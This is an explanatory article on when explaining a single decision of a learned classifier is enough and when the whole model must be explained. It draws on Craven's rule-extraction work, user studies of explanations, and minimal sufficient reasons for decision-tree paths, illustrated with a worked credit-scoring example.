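# Explaining one decision of a learned classifier or explaining the whole model: when the single decision is enough

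## What is being explained: one decision or the whole model

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A hospital might use one to separate patients who probably have heart disease from those who probably do not. It receives each patient as a list of features, which are measured properties such as sex, cholesterol level and electrocardiogram result. Programmers can write the classification rule by hand, but for hard tasks they usually use a learning algorithm, which builds a rule from examples whose classes are already known. The rule it builds is the learned model, which older texts call a hypothesis.

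Explaining a model can mean explaining the whole model or a single decision. A whole-model explanation describes how the model classifies all the inputs it may receive. A single-decision explanation shows why the model gave one input its class, such as why it classified a patient with certain readings as diseased. Someone who needs one kind of explanation may not need the other. How hard either is to produce depends a good deal on the form of the learned model. Two forms common in the literature are decision trees and neural networks.

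### Trees and networks

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), gives a made-up one for heart disease. The first test is on the patient's resting electrocardiogram, which can be normal, abnormal or show hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle). One of these results settles the class, and the other two each lead to a second test, one on sex and the other on whether cholesterol exceeds 200. Every path ends at a leaf, a point labelled "disease" or "okay". To classify a patient, the program starts at the top and follows the branches that match the patient's values. To learn a tree, the algorithm picks the test that best separates the training examples by class, splits the examples accordingly, and repeats the procedure on each part. Anyone can read the resulting tree, at least while it is small.

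A neural network stores its rule as numbers. It consists of units arranged in layers, and the units of the first layer hold the features. Every later unit multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and turns the sum into an output. In the simplest case, the output is 1 if the sum exceeds zero and 0 otherwise. Most networks use a smooth curve instead of this step, because the usual learning method adjusts the weights gradually and relies on calculating how a small change affects the error. There are usually hidden layers between the inputs and the output, and their units combine the features in ways that nobody specified in advance.

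People who care about understanding may still use a model they can't read, usually because it is more accurate. On data about 303 heart patients, with 13 features each, Craven's networks classified 84.5 percent of held-out patients correctly, against 74.6 percent for C4.5, then a standard program for learning decision trees. Craven chose the data sets because networks did better on them, so we can't generalize from this gap to all classifiers, but it shows that insisting on a readable model can lower accuracy.

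The heart networks had on average about 267 weights and constants. Those for another of Craven's tasks, recognising the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, had 2,641. Hundreds of weights are much harder to interpret than one, and this is only the first difficulty Craven lists. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, so a reader usually cannot tell how a feature affects the answer by considering it alone. Hidden units also do not always correspond to anything a doctor would have a name for. A meaningful property may be spread over many units while each unit plays a part in many properties, which researchers call a distributed representation.

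Larger networks have not been any easier to understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the study of distributed representations to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work and open their survey by conceding that people still do not understand how neural networks work. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews one proposed reason: a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions (roughly, units), so a single unit ends up responding to several properties.

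### A network small enough to read

Craven's thesis also contains a network that anybody can work through with a pencil. It has five inputs, x1 to x5, each either true (1) or false (0), and one output unit with a threshold. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the constant, or threshold term, is −9. The unit's answer is therefore positive exactly when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0.

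Some things are visible straight away. The input x4 has weight 0 and never matters, and x5 can only count against a positive answer. The rest takes a little arithmetic. If x1 is false, the sum can reach at most 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so no input without x1 is positive. If x1 is true, the sum starts at −3, and each of x2 and x3 adds 4 while x5 takes 4 away. One of x2 and x3 is then enough if x5 is false, and both are necessary if x5 is true. That gives three rules for a positive answer:

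- x1 and x2 and x3
- x1 and x2 and not x5
- x1 and x3 and not x5

An input is positive if at least one rule applies and negative if none does. Of the 32 possible inputs, 8 are positive. The rules are an exact whole-model explanation of the five-input unit because they give the same answer as the weights on all 32 inputs.

For an input with x1, x2 and x4 true and x3 and x5 false, the sum is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the answer is positive. Only the second rule applies, since the other two both require x3. The explanation of this decision is that x1 and x2 were true and x5 was false. It leaves out x3 and x4 because neither made any difference.

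Craven's check of this rule shows why it can leave out x3 and x4. With x1 and x2 true and x5 false, the sum without x3 and x4 is 1. Those two inputs can add between 0 and 4, so the total stays above zero. (The thesis gives the upper limit as 6, but this is a slip, because x3 has weight 4 and x4 has weight 0. Craven's article with Jude Shavlik a year later, *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997), has the correct 4.) The rule needs all three of its conditions. Without the condition on x5, the sum could fall to −3, and it could also fall below zero without the condition on x1 or x2.

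A person who asked only about this input needs only the second rule. The other two are true of the unit and irrelevant to this input. For other inputs, more than one rule can apply. If x1, x2 and x3 are all true and x5 is false, all three rules apply, and the one decision has three correct explanations of equal length.

### Two meanings of "local"

Current literature calls single-decision explanations local and whole-model explanations global. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) say that local methods aim to understand why a model made a certain prediction for a given input or a group of nearby inputs, while global methods describe the behaviour of the model as a whole. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives much the same definitions. A local explanation gives reasoning for the prediction on one input, and a global explanation characterises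 the model's reasoning over a wider region of inputs, independently of any particular one. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* makes a slightly different distinction, between individual predictions and datasets, which is closer to what people can compute when there are too many possible inputs to list.

In the 1990s, papers on rule extraction used "local" in a different sense from the modern one. Rule extraction means producing readable rules, or a tree, that reproduce or approximate the classifications of a trained model. Craven and Shavlik call a method global if its rules describe the behaviour of the whole network, and local if they describe the behaviour of individual units. Alexander and Mozer, who worked on local methods in this sense, write of extracting rules "on a unit-by-unit basis".

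Craven illustrates unit-by-unit extraction with a network that has three hidden units. The first is on when x1 and x2 are true, the second when x2, x3 and x4 are true, and the third when x5 is true. The output is positive when any hidden unit is on. Together, these descriptions of single units give a rule for every decision the network can make: the output is positive if x1 and x2 are true, or x2, x3 and x4 are true, or x5 is true. So combining the results of a method that Craven calls local gives an explanation that Carrillo and colleagues would call global. The old distinction does not apply to the five-input unit, because that network has only one unit to describe.

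Rule extraction in the 1990s mostly tried to explain the whole network. According to *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), later work concentrated on individual predictions, and recent research is increasingly returning to the whole model.

### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

Three rules describe the five-input unit perfectly. Craven points out that a finite set of rules can always describe a model exactly when both the features and the classes are discrete, because there are only finitely many inputs. But that description may be too long for anyone to read, and many real problems have continuous features, such as cholesterol. Whole-model explanations of real networks are therefore usually approximations, so it matters how accurate they are.

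Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the explanation's prediction agrees with the model's, and accuracy is the share on which a prediction is correct. The three rules agree with the five-input unit on every input, so their fidelity is 100 percent regardless of the unit's task or accuracy.

Craven measured both quantities for decision trees extracted from trained networks. On the heart data, the trees agreed with their networks on 96.0 percent of held-out patients and were correct on 83.2 percent, slightly less than the networks' 84.5 percent. With only two classes, either the tree or the network must be right whenever they disagree, so these figures imply that the network was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. The two measures differ much more on another of Craven's tasks, diagnosing faults in telephone lines. There the extracted trees described the model fairly well, agreeing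 with it on 89.3 percent of cases, but they were a poor guide to the true faults, with only 63.3 percent of cases correct. The model itself, a combination of twenty networks, was correct on 65.3 percent.

Fidelity is an average, so a tree with high fidelity can still fail to explain a single decision. At 96 percent fidelity, the tree and the network assign different classes to 4 patients in 100. For those patients, the tree gives reasons for a conclusion the network did not reach, and the fidelity figure doesn't show which patients they are.

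Comprehensibility, the ease with which people can inspect and understand a model, is harder to measure. Craven calls measuring it problematic and uses size instead, counting the tests in a tree and the feature mentions in those tests. The extracted heart trees averaged 10.7 tests and 24.4 feature mentions. This measure assumes that, other things being equal, simpler descriptions are easier to understand. Craven cites psychological work to support the idea that people prefer simple concepts, but the measure itself involves no readers. It also conflicts with fidelity, since a larger tree can often match the network more closely. By the same count, the three rules of the five-input unit contain nine feature mentions, and the explanation of the one decision above contains three.

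### Craven's observation about individual classifications

Craven's thesis lists several reasons for wanting comprehensible models, including checking a system before trusting it and discovering something new in the data. Another reason is explanation. Crediting Gallant's *Neural network learning and expert systems* (1993), Craven writes that in some domains a complete description of the learned model is unnecessary, but it is desirable to be able to explain how the model classified individual examples. Craven adds that if the learned model is understandable, people can use it to explain its classifications in particular cases.

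Craven offers the claim about need as an observation, with a citation, but does not name the domains or give a test for recognising them. Most of the thesis is about describing whole networks. The claim about means is easier to defend. Carrillo and colleagues also make it, a quarter of a century later, calling it straightforward that anyone who can interpret a model globally can explain a single prediction. The five-input unit supports this, since someone who has the three rules can explain a positive input by finding a rule that applies to it.

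But Craven's two sentences imply only that an understandable model is sufficient for explaining single decisions, not that it is necessary. In the worked example, the arithmetic that confirmed "x1 and x2 and not x5" used only the weights and the one input, so it didn't require knowing the other two rules.

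## Deciding whether one decision is all that needs explaining

For the domains that Craven left unnamed, a workable way to decide whether explaining one decision is enough is to consider who wants the explanation, what they will do with it, and, most importantly, whether the right thing to do depends on how the model treats other inputs. A patient who wants to check that the hospital recorded the right cholesterol level only needs to know which readings affected their own result. A hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier needs to know more, because it would use the classifier on thousands of future patients and can learn little about them from the reasons for one patient's result.

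Knowing who is asking is useful mainly because it suggests what they will do with the explanation. It isn't enough to decide whether they need one decision explained or the whole model, since the same doctor may ask about one patient during a clinic and about the model in general at a purchasing meeting.

### Craven's five purposes

Craven gives five reasons for wanting a model that people can understand: validation, discovery, explanation, improving accuracy and refinement. The test sorts these reasons fairly well by the kind of explanation they need, though Craven does not sort them that way.

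Explanation, in Craven's narrow sense, needs only the single decision.

Validation means gaining confidence in a system by learning how it reaches its decisions. Craven thinks this matters most for systems in positions of trust, such as those used in medical diagnosis. Explaining a single decision can be enough to reject a model if the explanation reveals a bad reason, but finding one good reason is never enough to accept it. Suppose that x5 in the five-input unit stands for something that should never count against anyone. The explanation already worked out for one input, "x1 and x2 and not x5", reveals the fault. But for an input with x1, x2, x3 and x5 all true, the explanation is "x1 and x2 and x3", and a reviewer who saw only that explanation would not notice the fault.

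Craven uses "discovery" to mean finding features and relationships in the training data whose importance nobody had recognised. Such findings are claims about many cases. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of methods for explaining language-processing models, mentions researchers who interpreted a model's internal representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts. An explanation of how the model handled one post might have suggested this idea but could not have supported it.

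Craven describes improving accuracy as using what people learn from a model to devise better features. Developers often start from a single mistake, and an explanation of that mistake can show them that the model lacks information it needs. But a new feature can change the model's answers on any input, so the developer can't tell from one case whether it is an improvement. Measuring accuracy on held-out examples will usually settle that, so the developer may not need an explanation of the whole model either. The right action can depend on how the model answers other inputs without depending on why it gives those answers.

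In refinement, people write rules that are only roughly right, and a learning algorithm corrects them. The people then want to read the corrections. A decision on which the old and corrected rules disagree shows that something has changed, but not which other decisions the change affects. Someone who wants to adopt the corrected rules needs to see them in general form.

### The people who ask

Calderon and Reichart match kinds of explanation to kinds of people. They say clients and customers need single-decision explanations because they care about decisions that affect them directly, and the "right to explanation" in European law reinforces this need. They say physicians must also rely on single-decision explanations. Scientists and business decision-makers generally favour whole-model explanations, which help them find broader patterns. Developers may want either kind, depending on whether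 they are debugging an unusual case or improving how part of the model works. Calderon and Reichart sensibly infer these needs from what each group is trying to do, but they did not test them by giving each group both kinds of explanation.

Job title is a poor guide to whether someone needs only one decision explained, because auditors can have different tasks. Calderon and Reichart point out that a regulator might only need to make sure that a model performs about equally well on two groups of people, which does not require knowing the cause of each decision. An auditor investigating one person's complaint may need to know whether the model would have given that person a different answer if the record had shown a different race, which is a question about a single decision.

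The advice about end users is open to a serious objection. A customer receives one decision, but a loan officer or a doctor who works with a model receives many and has to judge which ones to follow. They need a policy for future inputs, which depends on how the model behaves in general, including where it tends to go wrong. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, credit Wick and Thompson, who wrote about expert systems, with the idea that users' needs change over time. People starting to use a system may need to know how it works, and once they use it for real work they tend to rely on justifications of particular cases.

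Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, take the objection further. They reviewed 37 user studies and concluded that experts in a field, such as clinicians, rely less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can judge the case from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. Their support for this is thin, because they cite only one study, which they also cite as evidence that adding whole-model information had no effect on users. Another study they cite did find an effect. In it, a written summary of a model's training data, known biases and intended use increased trust and made people less inclined to accept recommendations automatically.

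The two surveys disagree about whether clinicians prefer explanations of single decisions or of the whole model. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review of what health professionals want, supports a preference for single decisions. It counts 12 studies that highlight explanations of individual decisions and concludes that professionals focus more on these than on the model's general logic. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, physicians report that they themselves sometimes explain how a disease or a diagnostic process works and sometimes justify a particular diagnosis from the evidence.

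*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of explanation with ten radiologists from eight British institutions. The radiologists judged from scans how far lung cancers had spread, received a recommendation from a simulated AI system, and then saw an explanation. Each worked on three cases, one with a heat map of the influential parts of that patient's scan, one with a plot of general concepts that the system had supposedly learned, and one with a decision tree showing its overall logic. Of the nine radiologists with usable rankings, six ranked the heat map first and two the tree. The radiologists also said they were most likely to adopt a system with heat maps, with a median score of 5 out of 5, against 4 for the tree. But they rated the tree more useful for accepting or rejecting a recommendation,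 with a median of 4 against 3.5 for the heat map. In interviews, they described the heat map as clear but insufficient for complex staging, and they trusted the tree most because it matched their own reasoning.

Only ten radiologists took part, and all of them saw the explanations in the same order. A consultant radiologist had prepared the explanations by hand to make sure they were accurate, which explanations of real models often are not. Only one participant changed a staging after reading an explanation of any kind. Still, the radiologists' preferences differed from what they found useful, which suggests that asking people which kind of explanation they like is a poor way to settle the question.

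In a larger experiment, reported in *Care to Explain?* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024), 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. They trusted local explanations more than global ones whether or not the AI's advice was correct. A preference that is just as strong when the advice is wrong can't be evidence that local explanations gave physicians what they needed.

### What people learn from each kind

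Dodge and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice unfairness. They trained a simple model to predict whether defendants would reoffend, using data from Broward County, Florida, that has a known racial bias. They then asked 160 crowd workers to rate the fairness of the model's predictions for six defendants each, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each worker saw only one of four styles of explanation. Two styles described the model in general, giving either the weight of each feature or the share of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome. The other two explained the prediction for the particular defendant, giving either the changes that would have reversed it or the outcomes of matching defendants in the training data.

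For two of the six defendants, changing the recorded race was enough to reverse the prediction. Workers rated these predictions less fair than the others, and the gap was wider among those who read single-decision explanations. It was wider for explanations that listed changes that would reverse the prediction than for those that listed feature weights (p = 0.02). Two other comparisons between single-decision and whole-model styles showed a difference in the same direction, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07 in each).

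The workers' own views mattered too. About a third considered it fair, or neither fair nor unfair, to use race in such predictions. Telling them that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction did not make the prediction seem less fair to them.

This is good evidence that a single-decision explanation can expose unfairness in that decision. It is weaker evidence that such explanations would expose an unfair model in practice, because the researchers had already found the revealing cases. They drew the defendants from a pool in which 23 had predictions that depended on race and 992 did not. Someone reading explanations as cases came in would see a prediction that depended on race about once in 44 cases, whereas the workers saw two in six.

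Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave people the harder task of working out a model's general behaviour from explanations of single decisions. Participants played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default, and coloured shading showed how far each feature had raised or lowered that estimate. The model was a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees that vote. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online. They explored the table, wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict for other requests, and then saw how many they had got right. They repeatedly rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 during the study.

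The online group rated themselves 4.33 on average before seeing any explanations and 4.75 afterwards. Once they had seen their test results, their average rating fell to 3.64. In the supervised group it fell from 4.60 to 3.73. Both groups did poorly on the test, averaging 2.66 correct answers online and 2.85 under supervision, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

Chromik and colleagues call this an illusion of explanatory depth, a term from psychology for people's tendency to think they understand complex things better than they do. But most of the overconfidence was there before the explanations, since the online group rated themselves above the middle of the scale when they had seen only the model's outputs. No group took the test without explanations or with a whole-model explanation. The experiment therefore shows that 16 explained decisions were a poor basis for predicting others,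 but it doesn't show whether anything else would have worked better.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) gave some participants a transparent explanation of how the algorithm worked and others an explanation of one decision, either as feature scores or as a change that would have led to a different outcome. In its preliminary results, the transparent explanation was much better at helping people generalise, both by their own account and when tested. Among those given an explanation of one decision, people who saw feature scores wrongly thought they knew how to obtain a better outcome, while people who read about a change that would have worked were in fact better able to act.

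An experiment by Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, seems to point the other way. They showed 40 pictures to 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and asked whether an image classifier would label each one "zebra". One group saw no explanation and was right 69 percent of the time. A second saw how much concepts such as stripes and a horse-like shape mattered to the classifier's zebra decisions in general, and was right 65 percent of the time. A third also saw the scores of those concepts for the picture in question, and was right 82 percent of the time. The general explanation alone did not help, and may have slightly reduced accuracy.

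The design favoured the single-decision scores. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task was inherently local, and many of the pictures were borderline cases, such as a cross between a donkey and a zebra. The scores also depend on the classifier's output for the picture, so they probably revealed part of the answer. For example, the classifier did not label the cross a zebra, and every score for it was zero. On the 11 pictures that the classifier got wrong, where users would most want to anticipate an error, the third group's lead was smaller, at 74 percent to 68 for each of the other groups, and not statistically significant. Nobody saw the single-decision scores alone, so the experiment can't show whether the general explanation contributed anything to the third group's success.

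People also apply single-decision explanations to cases they don't cover. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about the score a model had given one credit applicant. One explanation was a set of curves showing how this applicant's score would change if a single feature changed and the rest stayed the same. All nine assumed that the trends would hold for other applicants, which isn't guaranteed when features interact in the model.

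Giving people more information, such as a whole-model explanation, did not reliably correct the mistakes. One interviewee looked up the model's overall ranking of features and was confused that it differed from the ranking for the applicant. In a follow-up with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues tried a chatbot that told users when a conclusion went beyond the explanation they were viewing, said why, and then offered an explanation that could answer their question. The chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

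### Why the results conflict

Studies that ask people how they feel about explanations tend to find little difference between the two kinds. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants based their trust on single-decision and whole-model explanations about equally often. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's written commentary to an explanatory chart raised perceived understanding by 0.364 for charts about one decision and by 0.323 for charts about the whole model. Such ratings are weak evidence of actual understanding, since the lenders who rated their understanding at 4.75 then got about a third of the questions right.

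Tests of what people can do with explanations show larger differences. Single-decision explanations did well when the question was about the case they explained, as with the defendants and the zebras, but badly when people had to predict the model's answers to new cases. One would expect both results if the deciding factor is whether the task depends on other inputs.

Part of the conflict is over what "local" and "global" mean. Dodge and colleagues call an explanation by similar past cases local because it is specific to the defendant. In the chest X-ray experiment, the "global" explanations were similar images from earlier cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*. These images did not explain the whole model, so the physicians' greater trust in local explanations is little evidence of how they would have received a whole-model explanation.

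Explanations of either kind may also fail to help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations of single predictions had no significant effect on trust compared with showing the model's confidence alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies of whether explanations improve clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

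### Questions for a new case

Someone who has to choose can ask:

1. What will the person do with the explanation?
2. Could the model's behaviour on other inputs change whether that is the right thing to do?
3. If so, which inputs matter: the same case with a fact or two altered, a particular group, or everything the model may meet?
4. Does the person need the reasons for the model's answers on those inputs, or only a count of the answers?
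5. What might the person wrongly conclude about other cases, and what will prevent it?

Suppose a bank uses the five-input unit to decide requests for a higher credit limit, and a positive answer means approval. Let x1 stand for a steady income, x2 for a long repayment record, x3 for savings, x4 for a phone contract and x5 for a recent missed payment. An applicant has the income and the repayment record but no savings, and recently missed a payment. The sum is 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3, so the unit refuses. The explanation is that the applicant has no savings and recently missed a payment, because with those two facts fixed, no values of the other three inputs can raise the sum above −3.

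The applicant wants to check the facts and contest any that are wrong. If the missed payment was a clerical error, the sum becomes 1 and the unit approves the request. Explaining the single decision is enough for this purpose, because the only other input that matters is the same application with one fact corrected.

The fifth question still needs attention. The unit refuses everyone without a steady income, but the explanation didn't mention income because this applicant had one. The applicant might therefore tell a friend who has no steady income that the bank considers only savings and a clean record. The experiment with 316 people suggests that the bank should state explicitly that these reasons apply to this application and that other facts may decide someone else's.

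A credit officer at the same bank has to choose which refusals to review by hand. The officer needs the unit's three rules, because the choice covers every future applicant and the officer could read hundreds of refusals like this one without learning that income is indispensable. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank approves two groups of customers at the same rate can start by counting approvals, without any explanation. The auditor will need the rules only if the rates differ and someone asks why.

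## Reading the explanation of one decision off an understandable model

If people can read the bank's credit model, the clerk can explain a refusal by picking out the reasons in the model that apply to the applicant, without a separate method of explanation. How the clerk does this depends on whether the model is a tree, a list of rules or a score.

### The path through a decision tree

The following tree gives the same answer as the five-input unit on all 32 combinations of input values. As before, x1 stands for a steady income, x2 for a long repayment record, x3 for savings, x4 for a phone contract and x5 for a recent missed payment.

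- x1 false: refuse
- x1 true: test x5
  - x5 false: test x2
    - x2 true: approve
    - x2 false: test x3
      - x3 true: approve
      - x3 false: refuse
  - x5 true: test x2
    - x2 false: refuse
    - x2 true: test x3
      - x3 true: approve
      - x3 false: refuse

Suppose an applicant has an income, a repayment record and a phone contract, but no savings and no missed payment. The program tests x1 (true), x5 (false) and x2 (true), in that order, and approves the application. The conditions on that path are the explanation, and they match the rule calculated arithmetically for the same input. Savings and the phone contract don't appear because the program never tested them.

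In a decision tree, everyone who meets the conditions on a path reaches the same leaf and gets the same answer. Every path is therefore a sufficient reason, meaning a set of feature values that determines the decision whatever the other features are.

A path can be short even when the tree is too big to read. In Craven's protein-coding task, the C4.5 trees contained 153.3 tests on average. But a balanced tree with that many two-way tests has only seven or eight tests on each path, so a biologist could check the reasons for one stretch of DNA without studying the rest of the tree.

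Real trees can be very lopsided, though. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports a tree for a thyroid data set with 222 nodes, leaves included, in which one path has 40 tests. Reading that path is hardly easier than reading a small tree.

Large models other than trees can also give short explanations. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone refused a large loan for having no credit history. The model may use many features, but the missing credit history outweighs everything in the applicant's favour, so it is enough on its own to explain the refusal.

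### The rule that applied

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the program tries in order, stopping at the first one that applies. This list also reproduces the five-input unit:

1. If x1 is false, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if x2 and x3 are true, approve.
3. Otherwise, if x5 is true, refuse.
4. Otherwise, if x2 is true, approve.
5. Otherwise, if x3 is true, approve.
6. Otherwise, refuse.

Rule 4 decides the same applicant's request, and the program reaches it only after rules 1 to 3 have failed to apply. A correct explanation therefore also has to include what those failures imply: x1 is true, x2 and x3 are not both true, and x5 is false. Saying only that the bank approved the request because of the long repayment record would be misleading, because the bank refuses people with equally long records if they have no steady income. The further down the list the program goes, the more conditions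 from earlier rules the explanation has to include.

The unit's original three rules don't have this problem, because they have no order and each is true by itself. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) says that if a set of rules joined by "or" explains the whole model, any rule in the set that a case satisfies explains that case.

### The terms of a score

The five-input unit is itself a score, and its terms show that the applicant's total of 1 comes from 6 points for income, 4 for the repayment record, and the constant of −9. But to say how much each fact counted, one also needs to compare the applicant with a baseline, either another applicant or an average.

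Suppose that 80 percent of the bank's applicants have a steady income, 50 percent a long repayment record, 50 percent savings and 25 percent a recent missed payment. The average score is then 4.8 + 2 + 2 − 1 − 9 = −1.2. The table compares the applicant with this average and with somebody whose five inputs are all false and who therefore scores −9.

| Fact about the applicant | Points relative to all inputs false | Points relative to the average |
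|---|---|---|
| Steady income | +6 | +1.2 |
| Long repayment record | +4 | +2 |
| No savings | 0 | −2 |
| Phone contract | 0 | 0 |
| No missed payment | 0 | +1 |
| Total difference | +10 | +2.2 |

Both columns are correct, but they use different baselines. In one, income counts most and the clean payment history counts for nothing. In the other, the clean payment history counts most, because so many applicants have an income that having one hardly distinguishes an applicant. The weights don't determine which baseline to use, so an explanation that gives points without a baseline is incomplete.

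For a refused applicant, a natural baseline is the highest possible score, 5. The applicant with an income and a repayment record, but no savings and a missed payment, scored −3. Of the 8 missing points, 4 are for savings and 4 for the missed payment, the same two facts that explained the refusal earlier. The facts that lose points and the facts that explain a refusal don't always match. An applicant with a repayment record and no missed payment, but neither income nor savings, loses 6 points for income and 4 for savings. Yet having savings would not have changed the decision, since the score would only have risen from −5 to −1. Points measure how far each fact moved the score, not whether it was needed for the decision.

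A score can be more flexible than this and still be readable. In an additive model, each feature has its own curve or table for assigning points, and the model adds up the points. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built such a model from about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home. One of its 23 features is an outside agency's estimate of the applicant, where a lower number means greater risk. A person with an estimate of 33 gets 0.782 points for being below 64, 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81. Everyone with a recorded estimate also gets −1.094, so this feature adds 1.799 points of risk to the person's score.

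How much a feature adds to the risk score again depends on the baseline. Somebody with an estimate of 73 gets 0.269 points and somebody at 81 or above gets −1.094, so the person at 33 scores 1.530 points riskier than the first and 2.893 points riskier than the second. Chen and colleagues sort the features into groups, score each group, and then combine the group scores, so an explanation of one decision can start with the groups that contributed most and then cover the features within them.

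### Conditions that the decision did not need

A path through a decision tree gives enough conditions to determine the decision, but some of them may be unnecessary. For example, suppose a tree computes "x1 or x2" and tests x1 first. If x1 is false and x2 is true, the path includes both conditions, although x2 being true is enough to make the answer yes.

In the credit tree, reading the path as an explanation can give absurd results. An applicant with an income and savings, but no repayment record and no missed payment, is approved on the path "x1 true, x5 false, x2 false, x3 true". On this reading, the bank approved the request partly because the applicant had no long repayment record. The program did test for the record and took that branch because of the answer, but a long record would also have led to approval.

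What the applicant needs is a minimal sufficient reason, which Izza and colleagues call an abductive explanation. Suppose an input v has class c. A set S of its features is a sufficient reason if every input that has the same values as v on those features also has class c. In symbols, where κ(x) is the class the model gives to x:

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

The reason is minimal if removing any feature from S makes this false. Minimal reasons for the same decision can differ in length. For an applicant without income, repayment record or savings, "no income" is a minimal reason for refusal, and so is "no repayment record and no savings". Without a repayment record or savings, the score can't rise above 6 − 9 = −3, and neither fact alone would guarantee refusal.

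One decision can thus have several minimal reasons. When x1, x2 and x3 are true and x5 is false, all three of the unit's rules apply, and each is a minimal reason for the approval. Income is in all three, and each of the other three facts is in two. The credit tree gives "x1 and x2 and not x5" for this input, but only because it tests x5 and x2 before x3. A tree with its tests in another order could explain the same decision differently. Someone who wants to know which facts the approval depended on would do better to see all three reasons, or at least to learn that income is the only fact common to all three.

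Refusals for lack of income are simpler to explain, because x1 being false is always a sufficient reason by itself. This reason also follows from a fact about the whole model, that nobody gets approval without a steady income. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study conditions of this kind, which every input of a given class must meet. Breaking such a condition always changes the class, so each one explains many single decisions. They show that these conditions are easy to compute for a single threshold unit like this one and much harder for a network with several layers.

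### How common the extra conditions are, and how to remove them

Five of the seven paths in the credit tree contain at least one condition that the decision didn't need. Rearranging the tests can't remove all the unneeded conditions. In a tree without them, every path to approval would have to be one of the unit's three rules, and all three rules would have to appear, because each covers some applicants that the others miss. But an applicant with income, repayment record, savings and no missed payment satisfies all three rules, and in a tree each input can follow only one path.

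Izza and colleagues prove a more general result about functions of the form "x1 or x2 or ... or xm". If the first feature the tree tests is true, the function is true. Otherwise, the tree faces the same problem with one feature fewer. So any tree that is correct for every input must have a path with m tests on which only the last condition matters. With 20 features, that path would list 20 conditions, while the minimal reason would contain just one.

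To see how often this happens in practice, they examined trees that two learning programs had built from public data sets. One program, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its paths to six tests. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in its trees contained unnecessary features. For the other program, ITI, the average was 46.9 percent. On the Cleveland heart data, which Craven had also used, the Interpretable AI tree had 22 paths, and 36 percent of them were longer than necessary.

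Even in published trees from programs that search for the best possible small tree, Izza and colleagues found unnecessary features in 55 to 75 percent of the paths. They also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and every one had at least one path with an unnecessary feature.

Their conclusion that decision trees don't deserve to be called interpretable, if the word means giving succinct explanations, is too strong for small trees. About two-thirds of the Interpretable AI paths were minimal, and on the heart data the non-minimal ones had on average 22 percent too many features, which is about one feature on a path of five or six. They also estimate that non-minimal paths affect 20.1 percent of inputs for Interpretable AI and 37.7 percent for ITI, but these figures count all possible combinations of feature values, which can differ a lot from those of real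 patients or applicants.

Their case is much stronger for deep trees. The 40-test path in the thyroid tree was reduced to five or six features, and a 48-test path in a tree with 9,969 nodes was reduced to nine. Some of that reduction comes from counting features instead of tests, because a deep tree can test the same feature several times on one path. Even so, a reader could not have guessed from the 48 tests which nine features were enough.

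A program can easily shorten a path by going through its features one at a time, letting each take any value, and checking whether the tree could then reach a different answer. If it could, the feature stays in the explanation, and otherwise the program drops it permanently.

For example, the path to refusal for the applicant with no savings and a missed payment is "x1 true, x5 true, x2 true, x3 false".

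1. Let x1 vary. If it is false, the tree refuses at once, and if it is true, the path is as before. The answer is always refusal, so x1 goes.
2. Let x5 vary as well. With x1 true and x5 false, the repayment record leads to approval, so x5 stays.
3. Let x2 vary. With x5 true and x3 false, both branches end in refusal, so x2 goes.
4. Let x3 vary. With x1, x5 and x2 true, savings lead to approval, so x3 stays.

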